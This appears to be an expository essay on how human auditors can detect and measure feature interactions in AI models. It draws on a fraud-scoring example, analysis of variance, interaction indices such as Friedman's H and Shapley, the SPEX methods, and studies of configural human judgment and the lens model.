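# Human auditing of AI reasoning that depends on interactions among interpretable features

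## What an auditor has to check when features interact

To audit an AI model is to examine how it arrives at its outputs and to judge whether people should act on them. Banks use such models to score payments and loans, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The auditor is the person who must predict, check and then approve or reject what the model does. Usually the auditor works from features, meaning inputs or internal quantities of the model that a person can name and understand: a patient's age, the size of a transfer, a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears with legal text. (Psychologists who study human judgment call the same thing a cue.)

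An auditor can start with features whose meanings are clear, but a model's output may depend on how those features combine. The auditor can know what every feature means without knowing what a given combination does.

### Two features and four scores

A model that screens bank payments for fraud might give each payment a risk score based on two features, whether the payee is new to the customer and whether the transfer is large.

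| | Ordinary transfer | Large transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 10 | 40 |
| New payee | 40 | 10 |

Anyone can explain what a new payee is. But nobody can state what a new payee does to the score without first asking about the size of the transfer, because it adds 30 points to an ordinary transfer and takes 30 off a large one. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), a statistics paper on models built from many small if-then rules, defines it in the same way and measures it by differences. For features that are either present or absent, take the score with both, subtract the score with each one alone, and add back the score with neither:

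10 − 40 − 40 + 10 = −60

The −60 is the effect of a large transfer when the payee is new (−30) minus its effect when the payee is known (+30). Zero would mean no interaction. For features that vary smoothly, such as an amount in dollars, a second derivative, taken once with respect to each feature, replaces the subtraction.

An additive summary is a description that gives each feature its own effect and adds the effects up. If the payment model scored 70 when both features were present, an additive summary would fit it perfectly: start at 10 and add 30 for each feature. For the actual scores, with the four cases equally common, the best additive summary gives both features an effect of zero and predicts 25 for every payment. The model never outputs 25. An auditor who relied on that summary would conclude that neither feature matters, when the two together determine everything. (The fraction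 of variation that the best additive summary leaves unexplained is the interaction share, and here it is 100%. The example is extreme on purpose.)

Some interactions come only from the choice of scale. If a model's score is 10 with neither feature, 20 with either one alone and 40 with both, the interaction is 10. But each feature doubles the score, so taking logarithms removes the interaction. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove the interaction in the payment model, because whether each feature raises or lowers the score depends on the other feature.

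Interactions can also involve more than two features. An interaction's order is the number of features that one must consider together, so a pair has order two. Suppose the bank adds a third feature, a login from a new device. On familiar devices the scores stay as in the table, while on new devices they are 10, 40, 40 and 70. The pair interaction is −60 on familiar devices and zero on new ones, and this difference of 60 is an interaction of order three. An auditor who tested only familiar devices would measure the pair interaction correctly for those devices, but would expect a large transfer to a new payee from a new device to score 10, when the model gives 70.

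### How combinations multiply

With two features, the auditor can read the whole model off four cells. That does not last.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | On/off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 256 |
| 16 | 120 | 560 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |

An auditor who spent ten seconds on each pattern of 16 features would need about 23 eight-hour days to go through them all, and would still have to remember what the patterns had in common.

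An auditor who knows what each feature does alone has to check whether adding those effects predicts what the features do together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) starts from the same question. It studies language models through sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active, often nameable features. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala take the 16 most active features, a realistic number for an audit, then keep some, remove the others, and measure how the model's response changes. They sample 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations of kept and removed features per prompt.

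For 16 features, 65,536 is the maximum count. In designed experiments, single effects and pairs usually account for most of the outcome, and strong three-way interactions are rare. If a model behaves the same way, 16 features need only 137 numbers (a constant, 16 single effects and 120 pairs), though that is still a lot for a person to check. An auditor can't tell from the features' names whether a given model behaves this way and has to measure it.

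### Three things an auditor may have to do

People use the word "audit" for at least three tasks, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

One task is to predict what the model will output for a new payment. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defense attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to verify the score and to argue about how much small changes in the client's features would affect it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs, which researchers measure with simulation tests.

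An auditor also has to find faulty rules, which takes knowledge that the model lacks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because doctors treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk. An auditor could predict the model's output for every patient and still miss the fault without knowing how hospitals handle asthma.

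The payment model could contain the same kind of error in a combination of features. Suppose the bank has always telephoned customers before releasing a large transfer to a new payee. Few such frauds succeeded, so the combination looked safe in past data and the model learned to score it 10. If the bank now stops calling because the score is low, customers lose that protection. An auditor who inspected "new payee" and "large transfer" separately would miss the error, because it is in the one table cell where the two features occur together.

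Somebody then has to decide whether to approve, change or remove the model. Lipton, writing about European rules that would make automated decisions contestable, argues that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to modify the decision if those claims are false. Interactions make the decision harder to modify. Suppose the bank distrusts "new payee", deletes it and refits the model to the same four scores. Ordinary and large transfers now both average 25, so every payment gets the same score and the feature the bank kept no longer affects it. Raising the last cell from 10 to 70 would be a better repair, but only an auditor who had found that cell could propose it.

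### Understanding the parts and running the whole

Lipton's paper also draws a distinction that much of the later work relies on. A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate the entire model at once or, more concretely, can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks that, given the limits of human cognition, it can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. His third notion, how well people understand the training procedure, matters less here. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by this scheme.

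The payment model is both decomposable and simulatable. Its features interact, but its four cells are easy to hold in mind, so interaction alone does not make a model too hard for a person to follow. A decomposable model may still be too large to simulate. Lipton's examples are linear models with very many inputs, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees, any of which can be less transparent than a compact neural network even though each weight, rule or branch makes sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise argues that enough simple rules will stop a person from working out the decision by thought alone. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), every simulatable model is also decomposable, but a decomposable model is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a human to reason about as a whole.

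Interactions make auditing harder because the meaning of one part of a model can depend on the other parts. Even in a linear model, Lipton notes, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In a model made of rules, finding rules that mention two features isn't enough to show that the features interact. According to *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, an interaction requires rules that involve the features jointly, but several such rules may cancel each other out, so an auditor has to analyze the full equation. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the target depended on eight variables, but the fitted model had 351 terms.

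*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability and decomposability separately. To test simulatability, participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. To test decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. For the payment model, the second kind of question has no answer until someone fixes the other feature's value.

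Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run a small model by hand and then state its output after a change to the input. Accuracy on the combined task fell as the number of operations rose, and participants could no longer do it with the largest neural networks in the study, which had a single hidden layer of three units. The page walked participants through the steps, which were multiplications, additions and comparisons, with one longer formula at the end. The inputs were named only with letters such as *a* and *b*, so the participants who succeeded simulated the model without knowing what its inputs meant. Their correct arithmetic doesn't show that they could spot a bad rule.

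Combining simple models can also make them hard for a computer to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which are sets of models that vote. For a single decision tree or linear model, a computer can quickly check whether a chosen group of features fixes the outcome whatever values the others take. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do this quickly for every ensemble of either type, and that two linear models are enough to create the problem. The payment model is a small example of such a pair: one linear rule fires when at least one feature is present, another fires when at most one is, and the score is 40 only when both fire. The proofs concern the worst case, and several kinds of explanation remain tractable for ensembles of a few decision trees. Some combinations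 of simple parts are therefore easy to explain, but an auditor can't infer that from the simplicity of the parts.

### Two expectations about clear parts

Researchers disagree about how far understandable parts will take an auditor.

The hopeful view comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into mechanisms that people can follow. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) argues for it by analogy with software. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand the network by going through them all. A programmer reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program has the same problem but can still understand the program, because its code is a compact description of what it does and its memory divides into variables that can be understood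 separately. Olah argues that we likewise need to break a network's internal activity into independently understandable pieces, so that each parameter can be read as a connection between two of them. We must still understand the operations on those pieces, which he expects to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program.

Researchers have since found many more interpretable components. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones that represent DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. More recently, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable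 Basis* that neurons can be described concisely and predicted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, which makes them easier to interpret, but an auditor checking one fact still has to consider many of them together.

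AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI models are complex systems with countless weak nonlinear connections, and that the organization between components reveals far more than the components do in isolation. It compares models to brains and to weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. Its most damaging point for an auditor is that a description short enough for a person to hold in mind will leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risk often lies in those cases. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of meaning that is lost when a representation only adds features. Such a representation cannot distinguish "Starbucks" as a compound of "star" and "coffee" from a text in which the two merely appear together. *PolySAE* addresses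 this by adding explicit terms for pairs and triples of features, however, so the parts may still be readable.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a philosophy paper, argues that anticipating a system's response to novel inputs requires understanding how the whole system is organized. This is close to the skeptics' view, but the paper recommends mechanistic interpretability as the way to gain that understanding. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's historical aim as both decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team has since moved toward work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier,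 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both moves are weak evidence about whether the original aim is achievable, since Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to catch misbehavior in models already in use.

The two expectations differ on how long the description of the interactions will be. If a few pairs of features account for most of what the additive summary misses, an auditor can list them and check them one at a time, much as Olah's programmer would. If what it misses is spread thinly over thousands of combinations, an auditor with a complete list of well-named features will be in about the same position as the bank would be if it knew what "new payee" and "large transfer" meant but had never seen the table.

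## Measuring how much of a decision rests on interactions

An auditor needs to know how much of a model's output individual features alone don't explain before asking how long a description of the interactions would be. The standard tool is analysis of variance, which splits the output into a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair of features, and so on for larger groups, then measures how much each part varies across cases.

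### Splitting the output into parts

For a model *f* with two features, the split is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The auditor works from left to right:

1. f₀ is the average output over all cases.
2. f₁(x₁) is the average output among cases with that value of x₁, minus f₀. The same goes for f₂.
3. f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is whatever remains of the output after subtracting the other three.

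With more features, the part for a pair is the average output for that pair of values, minus the constant and the two single-feature parts. The part for a triple is the average output for those three values, minus the constant and the parts for the single features and pairs within the triple. Continuing this way up to the full set of features gives parts that add up to the exact output. Features can also be continuous instead of on/off. The parts are then curves and surfaces, and statisticians call the method *functional* analysis of variance.

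If the features vary independently of one another, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

Var(f) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

The interaction share is V₁₂ divided by Var(f). With more than two features, it is the variance of all the pair and higher-order parts divided by Var(f).

The payment model scores 10 when neither or both of its features are present and 40 when exactly one is. If each feature is present in half of all payments, both single-feature parts are zero and every score is 15 points away from the average of 25. The pair part therefore accounts for all of the variance, 15² = 225, so the interaction share is 100%.

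Few banks see that many large transfers to new payees, so suppose instead that each feature is present, independently, in 5% of payments. The average score is then 12.85. Payments to new payees average 38.5 and payments to known payees 11.5, a difference of 27. An on/off feature that is present with probability *p* contributes p(1 − p) times the square of that difference to the variance, here 0.0475 × 27² = 34.63. The two features together contribute 69.26 of a total variance of 77.38, which leaves 8.12, or about 10.5%, for the interaction.

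| | Share of payments | Model's score | Additive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90.25% | 10 | 10.15 |
| New payee only | 4.75% | 40 | 37.15 |
| Large transfer only | 4.75% | 40 | 37.15 |
| Both | 0.25% | 10 | 64.15 |

The model is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of payments has changed. When half of all transfers are large, the +30 and −30 effects of a new payee cancel, so the feature appears to have no effect. When 95% are ordinary, the −30 rarely applies, and the feature appears to add 27. The additive summary is then nearly right for 399 payments in 400 and wrong by 54 points for the remaining payment.

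Ma and colleagues prove a general formula for this. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, an interaction among *k* features contributes

[p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (average size of the interaction)²

to the variance. The payment model's interaction is −60 throughout. At 50% it contributes 3,600/16 = 225, and at 5% it contributes 0.00226 × 3,600 = 8.12. Each further feature multiplies the contribution by another p(1 − p), so a three-way interaction of the same size would contribute 56 at 50% but only 0.39 at 5%. Measured by variance, high-order interactions among rare features all but vanish, however large they are when they occur.

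| Each feature present in | Payments with both | Interaction share | Additive summary's score for both (model: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 100% | 25 |
| 20% | 1 in 25 | 47% | 48 |
| 5% | 1 in 400 | 10.5% | 64 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 69 |

As the interaction share falls, the error in the one cell that matters grows. A low share means the additive summary will seldom be far off on payments like those in the sample, but it doesn't limit how far off the summary can be for a particular payment. The mix of payments can also change. If fraudsters learn that large transfers to new payees score 10, they will send more of them, and a share of 10.5% calculated from last year's records will no longer describe the payments the bank receives.

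Frequencies can also fail to show that a feature matters. *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making* gives the example of a cue that predicts nothing by itself but changes how well another cue predicts. When the second cue takes one value, the first is right 90% of the time, and when it takes the other value, the first is right 50% of the time. To anyone who ignored the second cue, the first would seem to be right 70% of the time. An auditor who ranked features by their individual effects and dropped the weakest would drop the second cue, and could then no longer tell when to trust the first.

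### Two stockbrokers

Psychologists were measuring interactions in human judgment decades before neural networks needed auditing. Experts generally say they interpret each fact in light of the others, which psychologists call configural judgment. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) tested this claim on two stockbrokers with about three years' experience each. Broker A listed the minimum facts he needed to make a recommendation comfortably. There were 11, including dividend yield, price-to-earnings ratio, and the trends in profit margin and trading volume.

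Slovic reduced each factor to two values, such as high or low. Eleven two-valued factors make 2,048 possible companies, too many for anyone to judge, so he constructed 128 of them. Working at home over three weeks, the brokers rated each company from 1 (strongly recommend not buying) to 9 (strongly recommend buying). Each factor took each value in half of the companies and no two factors were correlated, so the study resembles the 50% version of the payment model.

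Slovic then measured the interactions in three ways.

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by single factors | 72% | 80% |
| Variance explained by interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions as a share of total effect size | 27% | 19% |
| The same, plus the single effects of factors that interact | 36% | 85% |

Measured by variance, the brokers' judgments were close to additive. Interactions look larger relative to single factors when measured by effect size, which is the average shift in rating points, because variance squares those shifts. Broker A's strongest single factor, the company's near-term prospects, moved his rating by 2.17 points, and his strongest interaction moved it by 0.48. The single factor's effect was about 4.5 times the interaction's in rating points and about 20 times in variance.

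The last row follows a stricter rule, which Slovic drew from earlier discussions of linear and configural models. If two factors interact, neither has an effect that anyone can state without mentioning the other, so the rule counts their single effects as configural too. Broker B's figure jumps to 85% because his three strongest factors all take part in interactions. (Slovic calls the 36% and 85% variance, but they follow from his effect sizes. The same rule applied to his variance figures gives about 9% and 75%.)

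Slovic preferred effect size, partly because the brokers' own estimates of how much each factor mattered were closer to it than to the variance figures. That is a weak reason unless the brokers could judge accurately what influenced them. Adding up effect sizes also counts many small effects in full, and some of these may be due to chance. Eleven factors make 55 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three significant interactions by chance. Five of Broker A's six interactions were significant only at that level. Better evidence that the brokers combined factors is that two interactions, both involving trading volume, appeared in both brokers' ratings in almost the same form, even though their ratings overall correlated at only 0.32.

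The stricter rule comes closest to measuring how much of the model a feature-by-feature description could misrepresent, which is the practical question for an auditor. It gives 100% for the payment model at every frequency in the table above. But it is crude, because it counts a factor in full even if another factor changes its effect only slightly. I would want to see all three figures together.

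Only six of Broker A's 11 factors had a reliable effect of their own. Four more, including dividend yield and trading volume, affected his ratings only in combination with other factors.

Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer had already used the technique on radiologists, who judged from X-ray signs whether gastric ulcers were malignant. *Analyzing Use of Diagnostic Signs*, which apparently draws on the same data, describes nine radiologists and seven signs. According to Slovic, the radiologists often interpreted one sign in light of others, but a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variability in their diagnoses, and interactions explained a share of variance comparable to the brokers'. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, likewise describes the gain over a linear model as small but significant. Both assessments are based on variance, so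 they may understate the radiologists' interactions just as the 7% and 5% may understate the brokers'. The technique also let the researchers trace disagreements between radiologists to how they used particular signs. Whether a judge's interactions make the judgments more accurate is a separate question. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measures this with a separate term in the lens model equation, which compares how a person uses cues with how the cues relate to the truth.

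### Reasons that come after the graph

Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three of his six interactions and asked him to explain them. He gave a sensible reason for each. For example, a high dividend yield raised his rating when profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. He explained that a good dividend makes up for poor earnings prospects, but a growing company that pays a large dividend is probably investing too little in growth.

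His other two explanations are harder to reconcile. When a stock's price and earnings were both rising, he thought the stock might already have made its move and be overpriced. When its price and trading volume were both rising, he took the volume as a sign of confidence. So a second good sign on top of a rising price counted against the stock in one case and for it in the other. Both readings are plausible, but someone with both kinds of reason available could probably have explained the opposite graphs as well, though Slovic did not test this.

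An auditor therefore learns little about whether an interaction is real, or whether the model is right to use it, by showing it to an expert and getting a good reason back. The auditor would learn more by having the expert write down the interactions they expect, with their directions, before seeing any graphs, or by mixing in some graphs with the direction reversed and seeing whether the expert explains those just as fluently. The expert's reason is still useful because the auditor can check it. If an expert says that large transfers to new payees are safe because the bank telephones the customer first, the auditor can find out whether the bank still does.

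### The scale of the output

Many models estimate a probability by adding up a score in log-odds and then converting it. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A second fraud model might start at log-odds of −3 and add 2 for each feature present. The bank holds any payment with a fraud probability above 50%.

| | Log-odds | Probability of fraud | Decision |
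|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −3 | 4.7% | release |
| One feature | −1 | 26.9% | release |
| Both features | 1 | 73.1% | hold |
| Interaction share, each feature present half the time | 0% | 5.8% | 33% |

The model is additive in log-odds. In probabilities, the first feature adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 46, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is steepest near 50%. Neither feature changes the decision without the other. A developer could truthfully report that this model contains no interactions, even though a customer whose payment the bank held would also be right to say that the combination was the only reason.

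The auditor should measure interactions on the scale people use when they act on the model's output. If the bank multiplies the probability by the amount at stake to get an expected loss, that scale is the probability. If the bank only holds or releases payments, the scale is the decision to hold or release. Log-odds suit someone who wants to repair the model's arithmetic.

Researchers studying human judgment faced the same ambiguity. Ogilvie asked people to rate 40 job applicants from six numerical cues, then compared a linear model of their ratings with a *conjunctive* one, in which high values on other cues cannot make up for a low value on one. Taking logarithms of the cues and ratings makes the conjunctive model additive. The linear model generally fitted better, but in one experiment the two fitted equally well when participants were told that a bad hire would be costly. Fit could not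 show whether those participants were adding up the cues or letting one cue limit the effect of the others.

Ogilvie also fitted models with explicit interaction terms, and these fitted best for a majority of the judges. But the terms followed no pattern across judges, and Ogilvie acknowledges that they may have been spurious. An auditor who tries enough interaction terms on the same data will have the same problem, and needs to check the terms on new cases.

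### Correlated features and untested combinations

The variances of the parts add up to the total variance only when the features vary independently. Slovic made the features independent by inventing the companies, and Ma and colleagues do so by choosing at random which internal features to keep. In a bank's records, the features have whatever correlations exist among its customers.

In an extreme case, the records might contain no large transfers to new payees. An additive summary (start at 10, add 30 for each feature) would then fit every recorded payment perfectly, and the interaction share would be 0%. When the first large transfer to a new payee arrived, the summary would predict 70, but the model would output 10.

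The auditor could break the correlation by shuffling feature values among the records so that every combination occurs. Some of the customers would then be impossible, such as a 19-year-old who has banked there for 30 years. The training data did not constrain the model's output for such customers, so the interaction share may now include strange behavior that will never affect anyone. Slovic avoided this problem by first asking Broker A whether any combination of factors would make a company seem unreal, and Broker A said no. Even so, the percentages describe the companies in the notebook, which are a different mix from those on the stock market.

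Correlation can also make an interaction between two features indistinguishable from a nonlinear effect of one of them. If the two features are nearly equal in every record, their product is nearly the square of either one. A model that multiplies them will then give almost the same outputs on real cases as a model that squares one of them, and auditors can tell the models apart only by testing artificial cases in which the features differ.

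Designs that skip combinations to save effort also make some effects impossible to separate. Slovic used 128 companies, a sixteenth of the possible combinations, so each effect he estimated is inseparable from 15 others. He assumed that the higher-order effects among these were negligible, as earlier work on judgment had suggested. He also used some of the higher-order interactions to estimate the noise. He points out that if the brokers did combine three or more factors, this estimate was too high, which would have made real interactions between pairs of factors harder to detect.

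The three-feature payment model shows how badly this can fail. Its score is 10, plus 30 for a new payee and 30 for a large transfer. The device changes the score only for a large transfer to a new payee, which scores 10 instead of 70 when the device is familiar. Suppose the auditor halves the work by testing only the four combinations with an odd number of features present.

| Combination tested | Score |
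|---|---|
| New payee only | 40 |
| Large transfer only | 40 |
| New device only | 10 |
| All three | 70 |

An additive summary fits these four scores exactly and correctly predicts three of the four untested combinations. Its prediction for the fourth is wrong by 60 points, and the auditor's data contain no sign of this error.

It is safer to sample combinations at random and test the summary on ones it wasn't fitted to. Ma and colleagues sample 384 combinations per prompt, fit their summary to 256 of them, and test its predictions on the other 128. The error on those 128 comes both from interactions the summary leaves out and from fitting it to a limited sample, so a small sample tends to overstate the interaction share. A random check is also likely to miss rare failures. If a model with 16 on/off features misbehaved on only one of the 65,536 possible combinations, 128 random tests would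 have about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

### Tools that search for interactions

An auditor with many features also has to find out which of them interact. Friedman's H statistic, which comes from the 2008 paper on rule ensembles, does this for one pair at a time. The auditor sets a feature to a chosen value in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for each value gives the feature's *partial dependence*, PD, and setting two features at once gives the pair's. After shifting each of these to average zero, the auditor computes

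H² = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂²

where the sums run over the records. H² is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the two single effects fail to explain. For the two-feature payment model it equals the interaction share, 1 at 50% and 0.105 at 5%.

For smooth features, a direct calculation on *n* records takes about *n*² model outputs per pair. With 1,000 records and the 120 pairs among 16 features, that is 120 million outputs, which is feasible for a small model but infeasible for a large language model. Because H² divides by the pair's own joint effect, a pair with little effect on the output can still score close to 1. Setting features by hand also creates the impossible customers described above. Partial dependence averages over all the other features, so an interaction of −60 on familiar devices and +60 on new ones would come out as zero if the two kinds of device were equally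 common.

Shapley interaction indices explain a single decision. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the auditor compares the model's output with different subsets of them present. For a large transfer to a new payee, the baseline is an ordinary transfer to a known payee. The large amount and the new payee each raise the output by 30 if added first and lower it by 30 if added second, so each has a Shapley value of zero. The pairwise index is −60, which shows the interaction and does not depend on how common such payments are.

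With more features, the index has to average over the states of the other features, which can be done in several ways. In the three-feature model, payee and size have an interaction of −60 on familiar devices and zero on new ones. The standard Shapley interaction index gives −30 for the pair, and a variant called the Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs, gives −40. Neither number is the interaction on either kind of device. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice auditors sample subsets or stop at pairs. They must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since a model cannot process a transfer that has no size.

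In language models, the features may be hundreds of words or passages in a prompt, and even listing the possible interactions takes a lot of computation. A prompt with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX, a method from 2025, avoids listing them by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It removes chosen sets of words, records how the output changes, and uses techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes to identify the few interactions that would produce those changes. It can handle around 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of model runs to explain one output. The method fails if the model's behavior is spread over thousands of weak interactions.

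ProxySPEX, from later the same year, needs about a tenth as many runs. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model's responses to prompts with words removed, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The reduction in runs depends on a pattern observed in language models. When several features interact, smaller groups of them usually have effects too. Decision trees grow by picking one feature at a time, so they easily find a combination if one of its features has a visible effect alone.

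The payment model at 50% is an exception to that pattern. Neither feature has any average effect alone, so nothing distinguishes either one as a tree's first split among hundreds of features. But an auditor who already suspected the pair could find the interaction with four runs of the model.

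## When an additive summary is good enough and when it misleads

If an auditor measures an interaction share of 5% or 10%, an obvious shortcut is to describe the model by its additive part and ignore the rest. Psychologists began taking the same shortcut with human judgment in the 1950s. Their additive formulas predicted judgments so well that psychologists started to argue about what a good fit proves, and most of that argument applies to AI models too.

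### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik used the lens model to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A forecaster, for example, views tomorrow's weather through cues such as today's temperature and rainfall, as if through a lens. The model compares how the cues relate to tomorrow's weather with how they relate to the forecaster's prediction. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes an example that Hammond published in 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' tested IQs was 0.47.

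That figure doesn't show why the estimates were no better. The psychologists may have weighted the scores badly or inconsistently, or the scores may carry little information about IQ. The lens model equation, which Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, separates these possibilities.

Write Yₑ for the thing judged (the criterion) and Yₛ for the person's judgment. Fit a linear formula to each one, using the same cues:

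Yₑ = Ŷₑ + eₑ

Yₛ = Ŷₛ + eₛ

Ŷ is the formula's prediction and e is its error. Least-squares fitting chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors, and it leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every cue. Each error is therefore also uncorrelated with both predictions, since these are only weighted sums of the cues. So the covariance of criterion and judgment has just two parts:

Cov(Yₑ, Yₛ) = Cov(Ŷₑ, Ŷₛ) + Cov(eₑ, eₛ)

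Now rescale Yₑ and Yₛ to have a variance of 1, which makes their covariance equal to their correlation, r. If the formulas correlate Rₑ and Rₛ with the things they predict, their predictions have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and their errors have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

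| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r, achievement | correlation between the judgments and the criterion |
| Rₑ, predictability | how well a linear formula predicts the criterion from the cues |
| Rₛ, consistency | how well a linear formula predicts the judgments from the cues |
| G, matching | correlation between the two formulas' predictions |
| C | correlation between the two formulas' errors |

C is easy to overinterpret. It is positive when the judgments and the criterion depart from their respective formulas in the same cases and in the same direction. This happens if both depend on the same combination of cues, if both curve in the same way with a single cue, or if the judge uses a valid cue that the researcher left out. An interaction that only the judge uses lowers Rₛ, as carelessness does, but doesn't raise C.

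A bank employee might score payments exactly as the payment model does, giving 40 when exactly one feature is present and 10 otherwise. Suppose each feature is present in half of payments. If the true risk of fraud follows the same pattern, the linear formulas for the risk and for the employee's scores both explain nothing, C is 1 and the employee's judgments are perfect. If the true risk is additive, the employee still uses the cues in the same configural way, but the C term and r are both zero. A C near zero therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores combinations.

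The equation also applies when the criterion is an AI model's output and the judgments are an auditor's predictions. For on/off features and a model that always gives the same output for the same input, 1 − Rₑ² is the interaction share. With each feature present in 5% of payments, the payment model's share is 10.5%, so Rₑ is √0.895, or 0.946. An auditor who predicts every score with the best additive summary has a G and an Rₛ of 1, and so an r of 0.946. An auditor who knows all four scores has an r of 1. These auditors differ only in whether they know about the interaction, and knowing about it raises the correlation by 0.054.

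### Judges in 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model statistics from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55, with a G of 0.81, an Rₑ of 0.79, an Rₛ of 0.80 and a C of 0.05. Putting the means through the equation gives

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.53

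This falls short of 0.55 because an average of products differs from a product of averages when the factors are correlated. Judges who matched the environment better were also more consistent (G and Rₛ correlated at 0.42), and allowing for that brings the result to about 0.54. Rounding, missing values and weaker correlations among the other terms could explain the remaining difference.

On these figures the C term supplies about 0.02 of a judge's achievement. Shared interactions look unimportant here partly because of the tasks psychologists chose, which lowered the average C. If an experimenter builds a criterion by adding up cues and random noise, judges have no interaction to find. Many of the experimental papers reported no C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those, which they considered reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data.

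C averaged 0.17 in the 27 tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in the 200 with novices. With these group means, the C term in the equation is about 0.06 for the experts and 0.01 for the novices. C was also higher when judges had to find or read the cues for themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges who found or read their own cues were relying on information that the researchers hadn't included. The experts may have been doing the same, so their higher C doesn't necessarily mean that they see combinations that novices miss. An auditor with an incomplete list of a model's features has the same problem, because an interaction and a missing feature can leave the same kind of error.

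G also needs careful interpretation. *Error Parsing* points out that correlations among the cues can affect G more than the judge's weights do. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.9, and the criterion depends only on one while the judge uses only the other. G is then 0.9, even though the judge ignores the only cue that matters.

The figure of 0.55 for human accuracy is also not settled. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* found a mean of 0.42 across 43 tasks. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) objected that earlier meta-analyses had not properly corrected for flaws in study design.

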